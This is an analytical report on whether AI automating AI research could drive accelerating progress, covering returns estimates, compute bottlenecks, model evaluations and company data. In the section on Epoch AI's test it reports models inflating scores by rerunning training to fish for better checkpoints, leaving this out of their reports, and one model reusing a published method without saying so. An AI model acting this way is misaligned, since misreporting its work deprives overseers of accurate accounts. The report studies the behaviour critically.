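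Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make AI software twice as efficient. The same chips can now run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

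The general model has two parts. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does on a fixed set of chips, and let *C* be all the research done so far. Then, in suitable units,

*S* = *C*<sup>*r*</sup>

where the returns parameter *r* is the number of times *S* doubles for each doubling of *C*. While people do the research, *C* grows as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, the speed at which *C* grows is proportional to *S*, because software that is twice as efficient supports twice as many AI researchers.

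To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *C* by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last but about 11 percent less time. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and about 19 percent more time. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

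| *r* | Time for each doubling | Efficiency after 6 months | Efficiency after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 7 times | 13 times |
| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | 21 times | 114 times |
| 1.0 | The same | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 589 times | Infinite after about 9 months |

Real quantities can't become infinite, so *r* would have to fall below 1 before then. But even an *r* of 0.8 could look like an explosion for a while. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that AI software efficiency was doubling about every six months at the time, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two because companies could run so many AI researchers at once. If the doubling time started at one month and *r* were 0.8, progress would slow from the first day but take just over two years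 to return to the old pace. By then, efficiency would have risen more than a thousandfold. Someone who holds the feedback claim should say whether they mean a single jump in speed or an acceleration that sustains itself, since only the second requires *r* to be above 1.

### What the data say about *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI automates anything by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Forethought, a research organisation, collected estimates for several fields, most of them from the research group Epoch AI.

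| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Main kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | Neural networks |
| Learning from fewer examples in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Neural networks |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Mostly hand-written programs |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 | Hand-designed algorithms |
| Solving logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | Hand-designed algorithms |
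| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Mostly hand-designed algorithms |

The last figure, 4, is very rough. It is the median algorithm family's improvement on large problems, 28 percent a year, divided by the growth in the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 percent a year.

Forethought then adjusted for what these figures leave out. Better training combines with improvements made after training, which might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and new abilities might raise it by up to another factor of two. This gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. But the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so Forethought cut the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are judgements, and they affect the estimate as much as the data do. Four of the five figures from Epoch AI are above 1, but only one would still be above 1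 if they were all halved.

The table suggests that an *r* near or above 1 is not unique to neural networks, since several of the fields progressed largely without them. That is some reason to expect similar returns from another paradigm, but a weak one because the fields differ so much. Forethought also cites a survey of algorithm families as a rough guide to progress after a paradigm shift. Over several decades, close to half the families hardly improved on large problems, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. A new way of building AI could belong to any of these groups.

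Newer work concentrates on language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the simple model treats enough weak researchers as a substitute for one excellent researcher. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress:

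- **Efficiency** is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do.
- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

A self-sustaining acceleration needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour.

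For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls 2.51-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grow 2.36-fold:

*r* = ln 2.51 ÷ ln 2.36 = 1.07

Tadepalli estimates capability returns from the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people, and since 2023 the length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of this growth to software and the rest to extra computing power, which gives returns of 3.45. When the inputs vary over their plausible ranges, efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56 percent of simulations, capability returns exceed 1 in 85 percent, and both exceed 1 in 49 percent.

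Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The capability condition matters only while some tasks need people. After full automation, which this model does not try to describe, only the efficiency condition would remain, and its odds are close to even.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people still do much of the research. Assuming *r* is 1, they find that this would require AI to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for each point it gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. They calculate about 9 percent per point from the speed-ups that engineers at Anthropic report, and they think even that is probably too high. They expect the figure to rise as models improve. It measures how well language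 models now assist researchers, so it would be of little use for predicting another kind of AI.

### The computing-power bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. How serious this would be depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula combines computing power for research, *K*, with research labour, *L*. If both count equally,

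research output = (½*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1, and automation then multiplies labour by 100 while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 1, where the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and even infinite labour would only double it.

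If σ is above 1, whether progress accelerates depends on *r*. If σ is below 1, extra thinking eventually achieves almost nothing without more chips. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier, in which case a fixed team of human researchers could have started an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible.

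The estimate of σ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies began using far more computing power per employee, computing power and labor are probably good substitutes. The estimated σ was 2.58, meaning that when wages rise 10 percent relative to the price of computing, a company uses about 28 percent more research computing per employee.

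But AI companies may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as their best ones. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

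The two results disagree on whether software alone could sustain an explosion. Neither is reliable, since both rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what each company used for training. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments that a company could run, so the data cannot show how companies behave when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

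Even the figure of a third is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and 90 percent to experiments. The figures may differ partly because the sources define research differently.

The disagreement is partly about how large an experiment has to be. Forethought points out that more efficient software lets researchers run an experiment of a given size with less compute. If they could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, each could run experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu reply that companies use the same improvements to build larger frontier models, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Forethought is right if small experiments reliably predict what happens at large scale. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss suggests that they sometimes do,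 but predicting how a familiar design will scale is easier than discovering which new design will scale best.

Research from 2026 has not settled this. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

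Forethought expects long training runs to delay an explosion more than prevent it. For example, if training became 30 times more efficient, a company could make its training runs a third as long and still put ten times as much effective computing into each model.

None of these limits would carry over unchanged to another paradigm. Byrnes expects a brain-like method to need little computing power, which would make full-size experiments easier to run. Forethought suggests that automated researchers who were short of chips might look for such a method, perhaps even designing systems directly instead of training them. But a method that had to learn slowly from the physical world could have a worse bottleneck than language models.

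### Where the efficiency gains came from

An estimate of *r* can only be as accurate as the efficiency measurement it uses. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* starts from three similar estimates, in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Their agreement can be misleading if part of the gain came from the models getting larger.

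*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tests this by training older and newer designs at different scales. Most of the changes they tested, such as the choice of optimiser (the rule for adjusting a network's weights), saved a modest amount of computing power, and about the same proportion at every scale. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer saved a larger proportion at larger scales. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level.

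*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that growth in computing power may be driving much of what looks like progress in algorithms. If nobody had discovered anything after inventing the transformer in 2017, but companies had kept training larger ones, the measured advantage over older designs would still have grown, and it would have looked like steady progress in research. By Tadepalli's breakdown, the paper accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed 2,700-fold, and everything else contributed about 2.6-fold.

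If automated researchers had to work with a fixed stock of chips, they could not count on gains of the first kind. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms make no difference until *T* increases.

They also give a reason to doubt this. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their companies were scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for algorithms that suited that stock, as university researchers already do to some extent. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a mixed example. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful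 chips. A shortage of chips evidently did not prevent large savings, but DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past rates of progress are a bad guide to future ones.

Researchers also disagree about which gains to count. Byrnes attributes only about a tenfold gain since 2018 to the core learning algorithm. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* replies that reinforcement learning after the main training run is also an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a much larger one that has not had it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes training after the main run and gives a much higher estimate. It finds that the computing power needed to match earlier models fell by a factor of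 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025.

The next table divides each of these rates by the same growth in research staff that Tadepalli uses, 2.36-fold a year.

| What counts as a gain in efficiency | Gain per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that help equally at every scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.09 times | 0.1 |
| The core learning algorithm (Byrnes) | 1.4 times | 0.4 |
| Less computing power for the main training run (Epoch AI) | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
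| Less computing power to answer hard science questions (Tadepalli's main source) | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Catching up with earlier models (MIRI) | 16 to 60 times | 3.2 to 4.8 |

The comparison is crude, because some of the gains date from before 2022, when staff may have grown more slowly. Both extremes are also poor guides to automated research. The lowest figure leaves out everything after the main training run, and the highest may include savings from copying other developers' discoveries. Still, the choice of measure alone can put *r* above or below 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

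If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the smooth curve *S* = *C*<sup>*r*</sup> also obscures the fact that a few events produced most of the gain. An estimate that depends heavily on one change of architecture is close to an estimate from a single case, and the next change may not be as valuable as the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. On the other hand, that switch was a smaller version of the kind of change researchers would need if language models stalled, so the historical returns already include one case of researchers replacing a leading design with a better one.

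### Ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues from the history of research in general that discoveries get harder to make once the easy ones are gone. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell 18-fold.

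This objection applies to every paradigm, although a new method might at first be like a fresh pond with plenty of easy fish.

The growth model already allows for research getting harder, however. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 78 percent more research than the last, and progress still accelerates. Thorstad uses the example of chips. If their capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over 4 doublings, so *r* was about 5. Forethought cites similar figures of about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Falling research productivity therefore does not show that *r* is below 1. Chip progress did not become explosive, despite the high *r*, because a better chip does not design its successor.

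Thorstad's stronger point is that machines will not far surpass people unless accelerating growth continues over many orders of magnitude. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would grow at an accelerating rate and become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a projection that the population will level off at about 11 billion.

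Forethought agrees that *r* must eventually fall to zero, since software can only do so much on fixed hardware. It sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human level, and points out that the first fully automated researchers will probably need far more computing power to train than a human brain uses while growing up. This is good evidence that large improvements are possible, but it does not show that *r* would stay above 1 on the way to them. At an *r* of 1.2, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about 320 times as much cumulative research. Language models have made a gain of that size, but computing power was also growing during that period.

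Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for growth to stop early. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process. This kind of temporary speedup is most likely where AI can easily check its own results.

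### What would survive a change of paradigm

| Quantity | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|
| The condition that *r* must be above 1 | Yes. It depends on how research accumulates, not on what kind of AI does it |
| The tendency of research to get harder | Yes, though a new method may start with easy gains |
| The existing stock of chips | Mostly, if the new method can run on them |
| The size of *r* | Only roughly. Estimates from other fields run from 0.8 to about 4 |
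| The yearly gain in the efficiency of language models | No. Much of it depends on the transformer, on scale and on data for training |
| How well researchers can substitute for computing power | No. It depends on how large the experiments must be |
| The time it takes to train a new model | No. Some methods might learn continuously |
| The growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete | No. It would have to be measured again for the new method |

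If language models stalled, forecasters would lose their most detailed measurements, but the estimates from other fields would still centre near or somewhat above 1. Forecasters would be less certain about *r* without having much reason to expect a lower value. But if language models stalled while companies were adding researchers and chips as fast as ever, the stall would itself be a measurement of low returns. How far it applied to other methods would depend on whether researchers had run out of ideas in general or only of improvements to the transformer.

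## Tests and company records of AI doing AI research

Language models have not stalled, so researchers can measure the models' research ability directly instead of inferring it from the history of chess programs and crop yields. They can give the models real research to do and study the companies that already use them for it. So far the models look much weaker in the tests than in the companies' records.

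### Rediscovering a training method

It is hard to test whether a model can come up with a good new idea, because models are trained on most of what people have published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test Epoch AI built around a recent paper that the models had not been trained on. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI told two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to each invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared each model's gain with the gain in the human paper.

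Sol achieved 15 percent of the human gain when the methods were compared after equal training time. A generous reading that ignores how much Sol's method slowed training puts the figure at 35 percent. The gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement.

The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, but did not mention this in its report. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several bad results. Neither model matched the paper's result, and Fable 5 could not match it even when Epoch AI supplied the text. The models therefore have trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

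Both of the original models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If chance moves a run's score by about one point, the best of ten runs will be about a point and a half above the average even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 wrote while working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would have to check all such work, which would use up some of the time the models save.

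This test covers a single invention and compares the models' results with a published success. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too, so the score does not measure how far the models are from a typical researcher with the same chips.

### Open-ended research questions

Epoch AI's models had a number to improve. Many research questions don't have one, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on such questions using what they call shadow evaluations. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet published them. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent, and the original researchers graded the result as if reviewing it for the conference.

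The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra money for chips and full access to the web. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data a model receives has changed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken chip servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

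The trouble began when those hypotheses failed. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all on thin evidence within fourteen hours, and then argued that no solution existed. Both agents regularly asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

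Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two questions are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The team also discloses, as a possible bias, that some of its core members are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon. They released the reviews and logs for others to judge. They also point out that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research of this kind rather than improving well-defined scores.

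The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's 2 percent result understates what the underlying model could do.

Both tests are also dated. Epoch AI scores Opus 4.8 at 158 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, while the best models of November 2026 score about 174. That gap is about a year of progress at the index's recent trend of 14 points a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. The results are good evidence that the models of mid-2026 were below the automation threshold, but weaker evidence about the newest models.

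### Code and the share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic has published more about its own use of AI than most companies. In June 2026 it said that Claude wrote 80 percent of its code. According to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October, the figure was over 90 percent by September, and the code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

Code is only one ingredient of research, and AI has made it much easier to produce. If every project still needed as much code as before, 45 times as much code would mean 45 times as many projects, and nobody thinks Anthropic has sped up that much. Researchers probably now ask for programs they would once have done without, and the models may write longer ones. Kwa (2026) made a more careful estimate from an earlier finding that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of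 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. That condition is quite uncertain, and Kwa says that some colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

The gains from faster coding are also limited. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the speed of a whole process is limited by the steps that haven't been sped up.

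The share of research that AI leads is a more direct measure. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. If the odds rose by the same factor over the next six months, the share would reach about 92 percent in February 2027. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over. The two tests suggest that it is harder, because the agents were worst at judging whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

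Anthropic's models produced the ratings behind the 26 percent figure. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' AI reviewer usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that human experts rejected outright. Epoch AI's models also oversold their own work. If Claude is similarly generous, the true share is lower than 26 percent. The rise from February is harder to dismiss because a constant bias would have raised both figures, but a newer model might judge more leniently.

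Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. In a 2025 trial, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

### Whether progress is speeding up

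The Epoch Capabilities Index is useful here because an outside group calculates it from many tests. The best score rose by 6 points a year until the first reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, came out in September 2024. Since then it has risen by 14 points a year. AI systems doing research can hardly have caused that change, since Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026. Progress sped up because people had found a better method, so faster progress alone does not show that AI is speeding up its own development.

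The index may now be rising faster still. Epoch AI fitted its 14-point trend to models released up to June 2026. Extended to November 12, the trend gives a score of 168 and a 90 percent chance that the next record falls between 164.5 and 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released that week, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter. That is at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later, so the high score is less likely to be one company's lucky result.

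From October 2025 to November 2026, the record rose at about 22 points a year, compared with 13 a year over the previous thirteen months. This comparison exaggerates the speedup, because the record in October 2025 was slightly below the trend. Measured from the trend line instead, the recent pace is about 1.4 times the earlier one. The index also covers mainly tasks with checkable answers. In an earlier report, Epoch AI warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

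The closest look inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

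Most of the public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

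METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though probably less in late 2025. If so, and if the total speed-up is twofold, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Even if Claude did its 26 percent of the research instantly, the remaining 74 percent would limit progress to 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach 1.8, researchers would also have to do the rest about a third faster with AI's help. That is plausible, so the 26 percent share is compatible with the 1.8-fold speed-up.

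Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes METR's confidence that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change. But companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more of it. One model that Tadepalli uses is

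software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (computing power for research)<sup>0.45</sup>

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms. Multiplying that by METR's 80 percent gives AI about 44 percent of the speed-up. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. This matters for the feedback claim because, if much of the gain comes from buying chips, it will last only as long as the company can keep buying them.

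Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The company's public statements had also been more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

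The factor of 2 matters because it is a warning sign under Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The threshold is much lower than full automation, since a company could reach it while people still led most of the research.

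By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment. FutureSearch notes that, according to Argon's official description, the model reached neither of Google's warning levels for automated AI research.

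In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements may refer to different models or periods, and Kavukcuoglu may have used the term for any case of AI helping to build its successor. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but Google made them itself, on an index outsiders cannot examine. The interview is a reason to look for newer figures, since something may have changed after October.

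| Evidence | Who judged it | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a training method | Epoch AI | 15 and 2 percent of the human gain | One invention, older models |
| Two open research questions | The original researchers | Two clear rejections | Two papers, graders knew an AI wrote them |
| Research led by Claude | Anthropic's models | 26 percent, up from under 1 percent | The company's AI rated its own work |
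| Pace at Anthropic | METR | About twice as fast | Most of the key evidence is secret |
| Pace at Google DeepMind | The company | No significant speed-up | Internal index, possibly out of date |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | Record about five months ahead of trend | Mostly checkable tasks, cause unknown |

### Separating a weak paradigm from weak feedback

As in the earlier calculation, failure to reach the automation threshold would be evidence against the paradigm. If AI reached the threshold but progress then didn't accelerate, that would be evidence against the feedback claim, whatever the paradigm.

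The present record is mainly evidence about whether the paradigm will reach the threshold. Language models have not reached it yet, since even by Anthropic's estimate people led about three-quarters of the research in August. But the share led by models had risen from almost nothing in six months, and that rise is stronger evidence for the paradigm than the two failed tests are against it. The failures would become serious evidence against it if several new generations of models kept making the same mistakes while their scores on checkable tasks continued to rise.

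Nobody can yet observe what happens after the threshold. People were still involved in most of the work at Google, so its steady progress is not a counterexample to the feedback claim. It does show that AI can write most of a company's code without a measurable speed-up. The doubling at Anthropic is some evidence for feedback, because believers would expect to see it on the way to the threshold. But a sceptic could explain it as a one-time gain from giving people better tools, with the returns parameter *r* still below 1.

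Telling these possibilities apart requires tracking both the share of research that AI does without help and the pace of progress beyond what extra chips and staff would have achieved anyway.

| AI's share of the research | Pace, after allowing for chips and staff | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Stops well short of full automation | Stays flat | The paradigm is weak, and feedback remains mostly untested |
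| Stops well short of full automation | Rose while the share was rising | The paradigm is weak, but feedback is probably real |
| Reaches nearly all | Stays flat through several generations of models | Feedback is weak, and a better paradigm would not rescue it |
| Reaches nearly all | Keeps rising | Both the paradigm and feedback are strong |

People outside the companies need to make both measurements. For the first, Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Human experts could repeat the ratings and run new shadow evaluations for each new generation of models. For the second, companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use for experiments, the figure missing from the dispute between METR and Tadepalli.

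Comparing companies would also help, because if AI is causing the speed-up, the companies that hand over the most research to AI should speed up the most. The contrast between Anthropic and Google fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence because it covers only two companies, which measure themselves differently.

Some evidence about feedback could arrive before full automation. If researchers' time were the only limit, AI that did 75 percent of the work instantly would make progress four times as fast, compared with 1.35 times at 26 percent. If Claude's share rose to 75 percent but Anthropic's progress were only twice as fast as before, either the share would be an overestimate or something other than researchers' time would be limiting progress. If giving research teams more chips then made little difference, the most likely explanation would be that good ideas had become harder to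 find, which would lower the probability of the feedback claim for every paradigm.

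## How forecasters changed their minds in 2025 and 2026

Many forecasters changed their predicted dates without waiting for such measurements. In 2025, when language models seemed disappointing, they moved the dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Several published their dates and reasons each time, so we can check what changed their minds and whether it should have.

### The doubts of 2025

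In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. When asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76 percent of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The question covered only one route to AGI and set no date. Someone who expected AGI by 2028 from language models plus one new idea could have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 2100.

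In a 2022 post, Gary Marcus, the best-known critic of scaling, listed three ways it might fail: developers could run out of data, they could run out of computing power, or some important tasks might not improve with scale. For the third, he cited a test of implied meaning, such as understanding that "I wore gloves" means no in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" The best model scored 80.6 percent, and most models hardly improved as they grew. Marcus thought any one of the three problems would force a change of paradigm.

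OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had hoped. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and argued that models still failed on problems unlike those in their training data. His case was almost entirely about language models, and he expected some other method to reach human level, so even if he was right, his case was only weak evidence against the feedback claim.

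GPT-5's measured performance was better than its reception suggested. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's estimate that GPT-5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model. At 80 percent reliability, this "time horizon" was only 25 minutes. One commenter took this as strong evidence against the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, because a graph published with that scenario showed four hours by the end of the year.

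The commenter had reasoned sensibly from a graph that was wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) admit that they had drawn the curve incorrectly. Time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace shown by the erroneous curve, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the model as they had intended it.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, shows why a forecaster could move their dates later even when progress was faster than the historical trend. He had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the 50 percent time horizon to eight hours by August. That did not happen, but the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, roughly 50 percent faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days.

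Suppose a forecaster had given a 0.3 chance to very fast progress and 0.7 to progress near the trend, and that a result like GPT-5's had a probability of 0.1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. After that result, their probability for very fast progress should fall to about 0.07, and their expected dates should move later even though progress had beaten the historical rate. A forecaster who had never expected very fast progress would have almost no reason to change their dates.

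### What the authors of AI 2027 changed

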